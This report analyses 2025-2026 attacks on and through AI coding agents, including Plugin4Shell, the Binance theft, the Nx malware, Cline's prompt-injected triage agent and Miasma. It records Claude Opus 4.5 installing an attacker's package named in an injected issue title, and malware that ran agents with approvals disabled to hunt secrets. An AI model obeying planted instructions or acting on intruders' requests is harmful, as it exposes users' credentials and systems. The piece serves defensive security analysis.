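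According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the attacker might be a dishonest author, someone who has stolen the author's account, or a new owner of the repository. AIR had earlier reported that 925 skills in use were, or had been, open to hijacking through their repositories, with 134,000 agents affected. So the attacker does need control of a repository, but getting it is not very hard. Unlike the malicious skills that criminals uploaded to the marketplace ClawHub, a hijacked plug-in could have been harmless when someone reviewed it.

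AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because an agent can install the replacement code automatically, without the victim doing anything. The company describes the severity as high, but there is no official score. It also says that millions of agents were affected, but this is the number that had the flaw, not the number attacked. AIR acknowledges that a marketplace can block the main version of the attack by accepting only plug-ins hosted on GitHub, although this excludes other hosts that the agents support and does not protect Gemini CLI. If most plug-ins are on GitHub, as seems likely, the main version threatened far fewer people than the headline implies. AIR sells its own marketplace and a filter for add-ons, and says that customers using them were safe.

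Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix is one line of code. After fetching a plug-in, the agent compares it with the pin and stops if they differ. Only two of the four makers had shipped the fix by late September 2026, when Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the makers' own pages.

| Agent | Fix | What the maker had published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179 (June 2026) | Release notes that do not mention the fix |
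| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | A changelog entry about verifying plug-in versions |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry found |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | A move of consumer users to another product |

OpenAI's changelog entry is the best confirmation from a maker. The version number for Claude Code comes from AIR's account of what Anthropic told it. Google told AIR in August that it would not fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product, so anyone who keeps using it will still have the flaw. GitHub's documentation for Copilot describes a pinned plug-in as immune to later changes in its repository, which AIR's finding contradicts.

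### Who is responsible once the user has agreed?

Claude Code's trust dialog was supposed to hold back a project's code until the user agreed, and a pin was supposed to guarantee a version. Nearly everyone calls it a product flaw when a program fails to do what its maker told users it would do. Vendors and researchers disagree about cases in which every check works as designed, but the user trusts a folder or installs an add-on whose code then runs and turns out to be hostile. Some vendors close reports of such attacks without a fix because the user chose to trust the source. Anthropic's advisory on the trust dialog makes the same distinction, since the flaw it describes is that code ran before the user agreed.

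The vendors have a strong argument. Programming involves running other people's code, and anyone who can put a command in a project's agent settings can also put one in its installation script or tests. A programmer who builds the project will run those even without an agent. The vendor can't tell whether a folder came from a trusted colleague or a stranger, but the user may well know. It is also unclear what a patch would do. If the harness refused to run any command from a project's settings, teams would lose a feature they rely on, and if it asked about every command, users would soon approve them all without reading them.

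Researchers reply that the user's agreement means little if the user cannot tell what they are agreeing to. Users usually have to decide whether to trust a folder before they have looked inside it, and one common reason to start an agent there is to find out what the code does. The AI Now Institute's "Friendly Fire" demonstration exploited this situation, though it misled the model instead of bypassing it. A repository may also change owners after a user has sensibly decided to trust it, and the user has no reason to reconsider.

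Plugin4Shell is the researchers' best evidence. AIR points out that the flaw exposed organisations that had reviewed each plug-in and pinned the approved version, as the makers intended. These users were the best able to judge what they were trusting, and they judged soundly, but the agent installed something else. The case shows that a sound decision protects users only if the software carries it out correctly, and users have no practical way to check that software. It does not settle the dispute, because the agents had a defect that everyone can recognise.

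Google's handling of Gemini CLI suggests that what counts as a flaw rather than a user's mistake can change. Google originally chose to have the agent trust every folder in a pipeline. It later changed that default, accepting that some pipelines would stop loading their settings until someone updated them. It could instead have told maintainers not to run the agent on strangers' code.

The vendors' argument is most convincing when a user is about to build and run a project anyway, because refusing to load its settings would then do little to protect them. It is much less convincing when the user only wants to read or review the code, because a general question about trust does not tell them that agreeing may run code. A dialog that listed the commands a project's settings would run, and let the user open the folder without running them, would address much of the researchers' objection while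 leaving the choice with the user. It would not help people who cannot understand the commands, and more of them are using coding agents.

### Patches and public vulnerability numbers

Much security work depends on whether a vendor accepts that a report describes a flaw. If it does, the vendor normally writes a patch, publishes an advisory and obtains a CVE number. Many companies run scanners that compare their software with lists of known flaws, and a new entry prompts them to update. If the vendor rejects the report, none of this happens, and a company may never learn that it has a decision to make about the reported behavior.

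Users can have little way to learn about a flaw even after the vendor has accepted it. Digital Matters found neither a CVE number nor a vendor's advisory for Plugin4Shell. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 listed nine items about matters such as dropped connections and scrolling, so a company that had postponed updates could reasonably have read them and decided to wait.

The Gemini CLI vulnerability received a CVE number two months after the fix. Google's companion tool for GitHub normally runs the latest version, but some engineers specify an older one to avoid unexpected changes to their pipelines. Those pipelines stayed vulnerable until someone updated them, and a scanner that relied only on CVE numbers would have missed the vulnerability before June 24.

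The entries also include a field for known exploitation, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds. CISA entered "none" for both CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-12537, but it did so on the day each entry appeared, and in the Gemini case only 15 minutes afterwards, according to MITRE. The field is therefore no evidence about what attackers did later.

Attacks that mislead the model fit the CVE system even less well. MITRE describes the Gemini settings flaw but not the ignored list of permitted commands, although Google had dealt with both in one advisory. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* criticises the three companies for rewarding researchers who found prompt-injection flaws without disclosing the flaws publicly. It argues that a stolen access token does the same damage whether the thief used prompt injection or a buffer overflow.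 The damage is the same, but a CVE entry is most useful when it names a version that fixes the problem, and no version of a model is certain to resist planted text. That difficulty is a poor reason for silence, because an advisory could still tell users which settings put them at risk.

Publicizing a flaw does not guarantee a prompt fix either. Researchers found flaws in the web browsers built into several coding tools, and in VS Code and Codex a single file could read a programmer's entire disk. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reports that both products were still unpatched on October 29, 2026. Reading files gives an attacker less power than running code, but a programmer's files often include passwords for other computers.

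For users, the most useful step is to install updates promptly, whether or not the release notes mention security. Digital Matters also advises companies to control who may add new sources of plug-ins and to know which repositories their pins refer to. Trent (2026) goes further in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* and recommends treating the agent as untrusted code. Programmers who start an agent in a stranger's folder should assume that they may be running the stranger's code, even if they only want to ask the model what the folder contains.

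## Agents used by an intruder who is already inside

An intruder who already controls someone's computer or account can open the agent they find there and give it instructions, without needing a planted README or a faulty harness. Because the instructions come from the user's account and machine, the agent treats them as the user's. This can happen even if the model and the harness are both working as intended.

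On that one computer, an agent running under the user's account can reach only what the intruder could already reach by typing commands, though using it may save the intruder time and attract less notice from security software.

An agent is much more useful to an intruder when it has access the intruder lacks. Suppose a company's staff share an assistant that manages servers through its own account, and a junior employee can't log in to those servers. Someone who takes over that employee's laptop can use the assistant as a confused deputy, giving it instructions directly instead of tricking it with hidden text. An assistant connected to many machines is also convenient for lateral movement, which is an intruder's spread from one computer to others.

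### The Binance theft of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which published a report on its investigation five days later. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the fullest account of that report and, like Binance, refers to the three employees involved by letters.

The attack began in June, when Engineer A, who worked on the systems behind Binance's wallets, clicked a malicious search ad and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned what Engineer A's job was and who else was on the team.

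In September, someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company contacted Engineer B through a genuine recruitment site (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). A supposed HR representative conducted the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust. Near the end of a later interview, the attackers had Engineer B download a coding assignment onto a work computer. Setting up the assignment ran malicious code, which replaced part of a legitimate development tool and connected the computer to the attackers. Binance says the engineer's security software did not detect it.

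On October 20, the attackers used Engineer B's computer to get into one of Binance's internal AI tools. Through that tool they compromised two more computers, which belonged to Engineer A and to Engineer C, who also worked on the wallets. Engineer A's computer held a token that allowed its owner to deploy software in containers on Binance's servers.

Nine days later, the attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, used the credentials they had stolen from Engineer A to deploy a container, and ran a script against the service that signs Binance's transfers. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, they took 233 million of the cryptocurrency XRP from five of Binance's hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet. They then took other currencies, including bitcoin.

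Binance said in its first statement, the *Security Incident Update* of October 30, that it had found no evidence that any private key had leaked. A private key is the secret number that authorises transfers from a wallet. The attackers apparently never needed the keys, because they could submit withdrawals to a system that would sign them. By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the money, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies the accusation.

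Some coverage gives AI a larger role than this sequence supports. The AI tool got the hackers onto two engineers' computers, and they used stolen credentials for the rest of the attack, but Constantin's article opens by saying that they used the tool to take control of the wallets. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, reports that Engineer A was trying to install a popular AI coding tool in June. That barely supports the headline, since an engineer looking for any other program could have clicked on the same kind of advertisement.

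### What Binance has not disclosed about the tool

Press accounts of Binance's report do not name the AI tool or its model. They also leave out whether the tool could run commands, whose permissions it used, and how it was connected to the computers of Engineers A and C. It may not have been an agent in the sense of a model that acts through tools.

It is also unclear what the attackers did with the tool. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among their techniques, which could mean that they gave the tool instructions as if they were Engineer B, or that they tampered with the tool itself. If they gave it instructions, nobody outside the investigation knows what they asked for or whether the model ever refused.

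To fix the problem, Binance rebuilt both the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool could reach more than it should have or that too many people could use it. On November 28, co-CEO Yi He said that Binance had loosened some employees' permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would now tighten them, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*. The article does not connect those permissions with the October 20 step. If they were connected, the access Binance had granted mattered more than anything the model did.

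Binance is also the only source for most of this account, and it has reason to stress how sophisticated the thieves were because it lost $6.3 billion. It has invited three outside security companies to conduct audits, and their findings could fill some of the gaps if Binance publishes them.

### Would ordinary software have done as well?

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only new thing about the theft was the victim's own AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other elements: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," he says. Cybore sells a system that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal would profit more from alarm about fake interviews than about internal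 AI tools.

His list looks right, though the attackers may have used AI where they did not need it. The day before Binance's report appeared, Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* reported that security experts believe such groups use AI to research and deceive their targets. Landymore wonders whether the photos and videos that persuaded Engineer B were made with AI, but says the report leaves this unclear. Any such AI would be the attackers' own, and they could have used it against a company that had none.

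It is harder to judge whether the October 20 step needed AI. Companies have long used remote-administration software, which lets technicians install programs and run commands on employees' computers. An intruder with a technician's access to such software could have taken over the computers of Engineers A and C at least as easily. The AI tool's reach was therefore not unusual, and how it compares with remote-administration software depends on what the tool was.

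- If the tool could run commands on colleagues' computers, it was in effect remote-administration software with a model attached, and the model may have contributed only convenience.
- If the attackers altered the tool so that it passed malicious code to the people who used it, the step resembled a supply-chain attack, and any internal program that all three engineers used could have served.
- If the tool only searched the company's documents and messages, it may have shown the attackers a way in that they would otherwise have had to find for themselves. Remote-administration software would have been no substitute for that.

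Binance's description fits all of these. In the first two, an older kind of program could have given the attackers the same reach, but only if they could use it from Engineer B's computer. Companies do not normally let a software engineer administer colleagues' laptops, so if Binance followed that practice, the attackers would first have had to steal a technician's credentials. But they could evidently get into the AI tool from Engineer B's computer, and it led them to the wallet team, which Engineer B does not seem to have been on. A company that connects a new assistant to many systems and opens it to most of its staff can give those employees a version of the access it used to reserve for a few technicians.

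The attackers also had other options. They had known since June who worked on the wallets, and could have messaged those people from Engineer B's account, posing as a colleague, or arranged another sham interview. Such attempts often fail, since Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, but these attackers had shown that they were willing to spend months on the job. Getting onto the two computers would also have been far less useful if neither had held a token that could put new software next to the wallets.

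The AI tool therefore played a part in the attack, but the intruder could probably have used something else instead. Binance has withheld the details needed to support firmer claims, such as that AI caused the theft or that it made no difference.

Segal points to another advantage these attackers had, unrelated to AI. An employee who suspects that a coding test was malicious can't report it without admitting they interviewed for another job on a company laptop. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance. But Engineer B downloaded the assignment in September and the attackers didn't reach the wallet team until October 20, so an early report might have stopped them.

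### The Nx compromise of August 2025

Segal also calls the theft the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's AI tools. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as large, because fourteen months earlier attackers had compromised Nx, a popular set of free programs, and then used AI tools on the computers of hundreds of programmers.

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building and testing software that programmers were then installing about six million times a week. Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's post-mortem, that the attackers exploited a mistake in the project's build pipeline, which treated text in a stranger's pull request as commands. This let them steal the token the team used to publish its packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software.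 The malicious versions stayed available for four hours. The team recognised them because they lacked the signature that recorded where genuine versions came from, but npm let people install unsigned packages.

Each malicious version ran a script as soon as someone installed it. The script gathered passwords and access tokens and posted them in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, three AI tools that programmers run from the shell. If it found one, it started the tool with its approval prompts switched off and asked it to list files that might contain secrets. The intruder in this case was a program that gave the tool instructions from the user's account.

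Strumpflohner says only that the malware "attempted to use" these tools. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, shows how often the attempts failed. Wiz collected the leaked data of more than a thousand of the roughly 1,700 users whose secrets had become public.

About half of the victims had at least one of the three AI tools, most often Claude. The malware could not use some of these tools because the account had run out of credit or the tool still required a person's approval. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini refused less often. Gemini's default rule against leaving the project folder blocked almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases, with all three tools, the AI searched only the folder that held Nx and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

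Wiz concludes that the AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases. The true rate may be lower, because Wiz found leaked files in 250 cases, a little under a quarter of its sample, and some of those seem to have involved only Nx's own files. Among more than 20,000 files, Wiz found fewer than 100 different secrets that still worked. The attack as a whole exposed over 2,000, so the AI tools accounted for less than a twentieth. The rest came from ordinary code that copied tokens from known places.

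Someone later used those stolen GitHub tokens, without needing AI, to make more than 6,700 private repositories public from at least 480 accounts. Many of the repositories contained more passwords.

The AI tools could open only what the script could already open, and a conventional file search would not have refused, run out of credit or stopped at the edge of a folder. Wiz suggests that the attackers wanted flexibility, and perhaps hoped that something new would escape detection, but that this made the attack less reliable. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) cites Paul McCarty, a researcher who analysed the malware and sees its use of AI tools as an extension of "living off the land", an old practice in which intruders use trusted programs already on the victim's computer instead of bringing their own. Intruders can use remote-administration software in the same way. Okta, which sells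 software for managing accounts, calls the episode a turning point, which is a strong claim given that the technique mostly failed.

The attackers were clearly experimenting with their instructions to the AI tools. Wiz found three versions in the malicious packages, and McCarty counted at least four. One change backfired, because the models began to refuse when the instructions presented the search as a security test.

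These failure rates are for models from August 2025. A current agent would probably search a computer more competently, though its developer may also have trained it to refuse more requests of this kind. But refusals offer limited protection when the request seems to come from the agent's own user, because programmers have good reasons to ask where their configuration files are. A person using a hijacked computer can also reword a refused request, which the Nx script could not do.

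## Installing malware through an agent

The attackers who compromised Nx used their victims' AI tools only to search for files. In 2026, other attackers used agents, or the add-ons and settings files that agents load, to install programs on people's computers.

### What malware is for

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. A credential stealer copies passwords, keys and access tokens and sends them to the attacker. A remote-control program lets the attacker run commands on the computer from elsewhere. Some malware provides persistence, which maintains the attacker's access. A worm uses what it finds on one victim's computer to spread to others.

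One program can do several of these things. Microsoft (2026) analysed Miasma, a worm that attackers hid in software from Red Hat. Miasma collected credentials for GitHub, npm and the main cloud services, gave itself administrator rights where it could, and kept watching for new tokens. It then used the stolen tokens to publish infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. It also planted a decoy token, and revoking it could cause the malware to delete the victim's personal files.

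Miasma searched programmers' computers and stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys used to log in to other machines. But its main target seems to have been build pipelines and the publishing credentials they often hold. An attacker can use those credentials to release malware under the name of a publisher that users already trust.

The malicious versions of Nx were identifiable because they lacked a signature, but the attackers in the Red Hat case published through Red Hat's own pipeline, so their versions had genuine signatures.

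### The agent that sorted Cline's bug reports

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers have celebrated 5 million installs. On December 21, 2025, they added a separate agent, based on Claude Code, to the project's automated jobs on GitHub. It read each new issue, wrote a first response, and could run shell commands. The job copied the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, so anyone with a GitHub account could add to the agent's instructions by opening an issue.

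The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the weakness later that month and describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). He tested it on a copy of the project, using an issue title that presented installing his own package as a routine step. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, installed the package in every test, though Khan does not say how many he ran. The package ran code as it installed, before the model could inspect it.

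GitHub keeps a cache for each project, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. The agent's job shared this cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. Someone who could run code in the agent's job could therefore tamper with files that the publishing job would later load, even though the agent ran on a temporary machine and had no permission to change Cline's code.

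The publishing job held tokens for npm and for two marketplaces for code editor extensions. An attacker with those tokens could publish Cline's official releases as well as the nightly ones. The developers had restricted what the agent could do on GitHub, but an attacker could get around the restriction through the shared cache.

### Five weeks of unanswered reports

Khan reported the weakness on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on January 8, to its chief executive on January 18 and to the company again on February 7. He received only a ticket number. He published the details on February 9.

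According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing tokens. It replaced the tokens for the two extension marketplaces correctly, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

Cline had a second chance to find the mistake. On February 10, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have still-working credentials for Cline's npm account and one of the marketplaces. Khan passed the message on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old tokens.

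At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm. That version remained current for about eight hours, until Cline released a clean one and revoked the right token. Cline later told Khan he had been right about the credentials and that the company should have investigated more carefully.

Outside reports put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000, while Cline's post-mortem gives no figure. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, from the security vendor grith, counts each download as a separate machine. Automated jobs download many npm packages, sometimes repeatedly, so the number of programmers affected was probably lower.

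The attack could have affected far more developers if the attacker had also held a working token for the editor extensions. Many editors update extensions automatically, and Khan had warned that a malicious update could reach millions of developers.

### A legitimate agent as the unwanted program

The attacker's only change from the previous release of Cline was to add an instruction in version 2.3.0 to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and messaging apps. Cline says that OpenClaw poses no security risk and that nobody took any user data.

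OpenClaw's makers did not design it to steal, spread or give a stranger control, so its purpose does not make it malware. It was still an unwanted program, and Cline's reassurance is a little too strong because an intruder could later have directed the agent. Nothing in Cline's or Khan's account suggests that the attacker tried this, and neither explains why the attacker chose OpenClaw.

The attacker could have used the same token to publish a credential stealer. The damage was small because the attacker chose a harmless program, and Cline's defences did little to limit it.

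### What Cline confirmed about the cause

Cline has confirmed that its issue-sorting agent was vulnerable, that the weakness exposed the npm token, and that someone used this token on February 17. It has not said who took the token or how.

Khan has evidence that somebody tampered with the cache. Between January 31 and February 3, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way that matches the traces left by a testing tool he had published. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. He also could not tell whether the intruder was a criminal or another researcher. In a later update, he says the person who published version 2.3.0 was "presumably" the one who had exploited the weakness.

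Other accounts state this inference as fact. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan published his findings. But Cline removed the agent the day Khan published, so nobody could have hijacked it eight days later, on February 17. If the attacker did use the agent, they must have stolen the token before Cline removed it and kept the token for at least eight days.

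Someone probably used the issue-sorting agent to steal the company's publishing token. The agent offered a route to the token, the cache shows signs of tampering along that route, and the anonymous message suggests that someone had the token by February 10. However, neither Khan nor Cline identifies an actual issue containing the planted instructions, so it is not certain that the theft happened this way. The incident does prove that the agent put the company's publishing credentials at risk.

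Cline removed its AI issue sorting, adopted short-lived publishing credentials and said that any future automation would have no shell. The company wrote that giving a model a shell in a pipeline that reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access." A model will refuse some malicious requests, so the two are not strictly equivalent, but it is sensible for a designer to assume they are because an attacker can keep filing reports.

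### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Users can extend OpenClaw with skills from ClawHub, a community marketplace. In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then available and classed 341, about 12%, as malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

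By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8%. The antivirus maker Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The companies looked at different collections of skills, which may explain the difference.

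All these figures count listings, not how many people installed them. They also make the attacks look more varied than they were, because the people behind ClawHavoc uploaded near-copies of the same skill under dozens of names. Koi sells software for controlling what employees install, but it published the names of all 341 skills, so others could check its work.

The ClawHavoc skills posed as useful tools, including cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and automatic updaters. Some had names that a person looking for ClawHub's own software might type by mistake. The skills' professional-looking documentation told users to first install a helper program, which was malware.

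On a Mac, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, chat sessions, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Windows users got a program that could record their keystrokes. In these cases the instructions were addressed to the agent's user, who installed the malware by hand, so the agent did not have to do anything. Criminals have long distributed fake video players in much the same way.

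The six skills outside the main campaign used other methods. Three told users to install a fake login tool. Two searched a prediction market as advertised, but each search also gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer. One posed as a weather tool and sent the attacker OpenClaw's configuration file, which can contain credentials.

The two search skills and the weather tool come closer to hijacking an agent, because the malicious code was in the skill itself. Unit 42 points out that a skill has the same authority as the agent, so a malicious skill can also act through any account the agent is logged in to. If the agent is connected to someone's email and calendar, the skill has access to more than most browser extensions would.

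Koi sent ClawHub's security team its list of skills to remove. ClawHub first responded publicly by adding a button for reporting suspicious skills, according to *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026), from the anonymous website Intelligibberish. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) also describes a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs.

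A reporting button helps only after someone becomes suspicious, and by then others may have installed the skill. Automatic scanning is a better response, but it works better on the two search skills than on the 335 in the main campaign. Those mostly contained misleading documentation that told people to download the malware from somewhere else. A scanner would have to recognise the deception in the text or examine the download.

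### How Miasma reached coding agents

Miasma is a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm whose code the criminal group TeamPCP published in May 2026. Red Hat was Miasma's first widely reported victim. The company's final bulletin, *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), traces the attack to a GitHub account compromised by a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. On May 29, the attackers used that account to put malicious code into packages that Red Hat publishes on npm.

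Red Hat identified 32 compromised packages, removed the malicious versions, and found that none of those versions had gone into a released product. The malware ran as soon as someone installed a compromised package, with no need for an agent. But the attackers had also changed settings files in the projects' folders so that the malware would infect the computers of other developers who opened the projects.

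The attackers used the same method more widely on June 3. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that they added the malware directly to other people's GitHub projects, along with small files that would make several programming tools run it. SafeDep sells protection against malicious packages.

How the malware started depended on the tool. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a settings file made the harness run it at the start of a session. In Cursor, the attackers planted an instruction for the model to run it, which the model might have refused. VS Code could start it when someone opened the folder, with no agent involved. The attackers also changed the command that ran one project's tests.

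SafeDep says opening an infected folder in one of these tools was enough to start the malware. Claude Code's trust dialog should have appeared first, but it would have done little to protect people who already worked on the project and had good reason to trust it.

### How far the worm spread

Ionut-Cristian Florescu, a software developer in Bucharest, maintains several free tools for building websites. The attackers infected five of his projects within 49 seconds. GitHub suspended his account during the incident, so he could not remove the malware, which other people could still download.

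Florescu had replaced his tokens and rebuilt both his laptops in May, before the attack. But the attackers had a GitHub token from January that still worked, because he had not revoked the permission that kept it valid. They had most likely stolen it through a malicious package in an earlier wave of attacks, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* (2026).

By June 5, SafeDep had found 123 infected projects by searching GitHub for the small settings files. When it checked again on June 11, 86 of them were still infected, 21 were clean, and 16 had disappeared or become private. A new search found more infected projects, and the current total is coincidentally also 123, across 56 accounts.

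Both totals are too low because GitHub's search covers only the main version of each project, and the worm was also in side branches, where programmers keep alternative versions. Some maintainers cleaned the main version and left the malware in the others. Most of the projects that recovered quickly belonged to companies or to maintainers who had received a lot of attention. The rest included the website of a Nigerian bank and coursework by students at the University of Chile.

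SafeDep does not estimate how many people's agents started the malware, and an infected project does not necessarily mean an infected computer. Investigators traced the original theft in two cases, and in both the attackers had got in by other means. Red Hat blames an editor extension, and Florescu's token probably leaked through a package. Miasma is therefore evidence that attackers thought coding agents were worth targeting, but it does not show that agents gave them many victims.

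Their interest seems to have grown. On June 9, an unknown person published what they claimed was Miasma's complete code, which targeted 15 coding agents, according to the security company Dataminr (2026). The worm continued to spread through ordinary packages too. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026), citing Microsoft's research, reports that on June 24 the attackers took over one maintainer's npm account and updated a whole group of packages in under three seconds.

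### The disruption to Azure Functions

Miasma most visibly affected people whose computers it may never have reached. Azure Functions is a Microsoft service that runs customers' programs in the cloud. Many customers send new versions to it through functions-action, a ready-made build pipeline step that Microsoft publishes on GitHub.

On June 5, attackers added Miasma's files to durabletask, another Microsoft project in the same family. Kurmi (2026) found in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* that the attackers had dated the change to 2020 and described it as an ordinary code edit, although it altered no source code. They used the account of a contributor whose credentials were also involved in an attack on the durabletask package in May. One possibility, according to Kurmi's company, StepSecurity (2026), is that nobody had fully replaced those credentials.

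Hours later, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, disabled 73 of Microsoft's projects within 105 seconds. One was functions-action, which build pipelines around the world fetch from GitHub each time they run, so those pipelines began to fail. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* (2026) reports that more than ten engineers described the same failure on Microsoft's support forum. A Microsoft employee on the forum first guessed that the cause was a policy violation, then blamed "an internal management issue" and recommended other ways to deploy software.

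Microsoft later explained that it had temporarily removed the projects while it investigated possible malicious content, according to a statement quoted in Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026). By June 9 it had restored them all and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded something from them.

The same article goes beyond the evidence when it says that the worm compromised all 73 projects. GitHub disabled 73, but SafeDep names only two Microsoft projects that contained the malicious files, durabletask and a collection of sample code, though its search could have missed others. OpenSourceMalware more cautiously called the connection between the shutdown and Miasma circumstantial. The malicious change that Kurmi found makes the case for a connection much stronger, but it does not show that functions-action was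 infected.

The response to the worm, rather than the worm itself, caused the outage. Disabling the projects quickly may well have been right, since functions-action runs inside customers' pipelines, where an infected version could have reached their credentials. But a takedown like this can also prevent customers from releasing their own software.

### Could the attackers have managed without agents?

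Agents played a different part in each case, and the attackers did not depend on them equally.

| Case | The agent's part | What the attackers delivered | How they could have done it without an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Probably the way in, and also the program installed | OpenClaw, a legitimate agent | By exploiting a different mistake in the pipeline |
| ClawHub | The carrier, through its skills | Mostly credential stealers | By offering fake add-ons for other software |
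| Miasma | One carrier among several | A worm that steals credentials | Through npm packages and VS Code, as they also did |

The case for blaming the agent is strongest with Cline, but strangers could break into build pipelines before anyone put agents in them, as the Nx attackers did in 2025. Microsoft analysed a July 2026 attack that compromised AsyncAPI, another open-source project, through a pull request to a pipeline that ran strangers' code with broad permissions. The maintainers of both Nx and AsyncAPI had configured their pipelines badly.

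Cline's maintainers had also made a mistake, but one they would have had little reason to make without an agent. An ordinary program for sorting bug reports doesn't need to install software, but Cline gave its agent that ability along with a set of general-purpose tools. This turned a harmless bug report form into a possible way to run code. Khan argues that agents give attackers an easier way into pipelines they could previously reach only by contributing code or taking over a maintainer's account. The Nx and AsyncAPI attacks fit his argument because both used pull requests, although opening a pull request is not much harder than filing a bug report.

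On ClawHub, the agent mattered mainly because it was popular. Koi had seen the same tactics in marketplaces for browser extensions and code packages, where a fake helper program would work equally well. Only the few skills that contained malicious code needed an agent to run them.

Miasma depended least on agents, since the worm could still have spread through npm and VS Code if every developer had stopped using agents in May 2026. Other attacks did as much damage, and investigators have not mentioned agents in them. SafeDep's *Mastra npm Scope Takeover* (2026) describes how, in June, someone used a former contributor's account to publish malicious versions of 143 Mastra packages, which installed a remote-control program. Nobody had revoked the account's right to publish when the contributor left the project.

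## Altering files and interrupting operations

Unlike the attackers behind Miasma, someone who only wants to cause disruption may not need to get their own program onto a victim's computer. An agent with a shell can already delete files, edit settings and stop programs.

The most obvious harm is the loss of data. An agent can delete files or whole databases. It can also encrypt them with tools already on the computer, which leaves them in place but unreadable without the key. Criminals who encrypt data usually demand payment for the key.

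An agent can also change files or settings without anyone noticing. It might alter a customer's record or loosen the rules on who can log in.

Other attacks interfere with running processes instead of altering data. An agent can stop a service or start so many programs that a server runs out of memory. It can also break a build pipeline, which prevents a company from releasing software. The Miasma worm indirectly blocked releases when GitHub disabled a Microsoft project that customers' pipelines relied on.

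### Why a quiet change can cost more than a deletion

People usually notice a deletion quickly because something stops working. Suppose an agent wipes a shop's order database on a Tuesday afternoon. The staff restore Monday night's backup, re-enter Tuesday's orders from their email, and lose perhaps a day.

Suppose the agent instead changes the bank details of three suppliers, and nobody notices for six weeks. By then the shop has paid a thief, and every backup made since the change contains the false details. If the staff restore a copy from before the change, they lose six weeks of orders. If they keep the current database, they have to work out which records are wrong and what anyone did because of them, and they may never be sure they have found everything.

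Recovery from either harm depends on having a good copy that the agent could not reach. If one account controls both the database and its backups, an attacker can have the agent delete both. If the change went unnoticed at first, staff also need a log that the agent cannot edit, showing what changed and when, so they can tell which copy is good. Restoring a backup does not reverse a payment or make a leaked password secret again.

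### The Amazon Q extension

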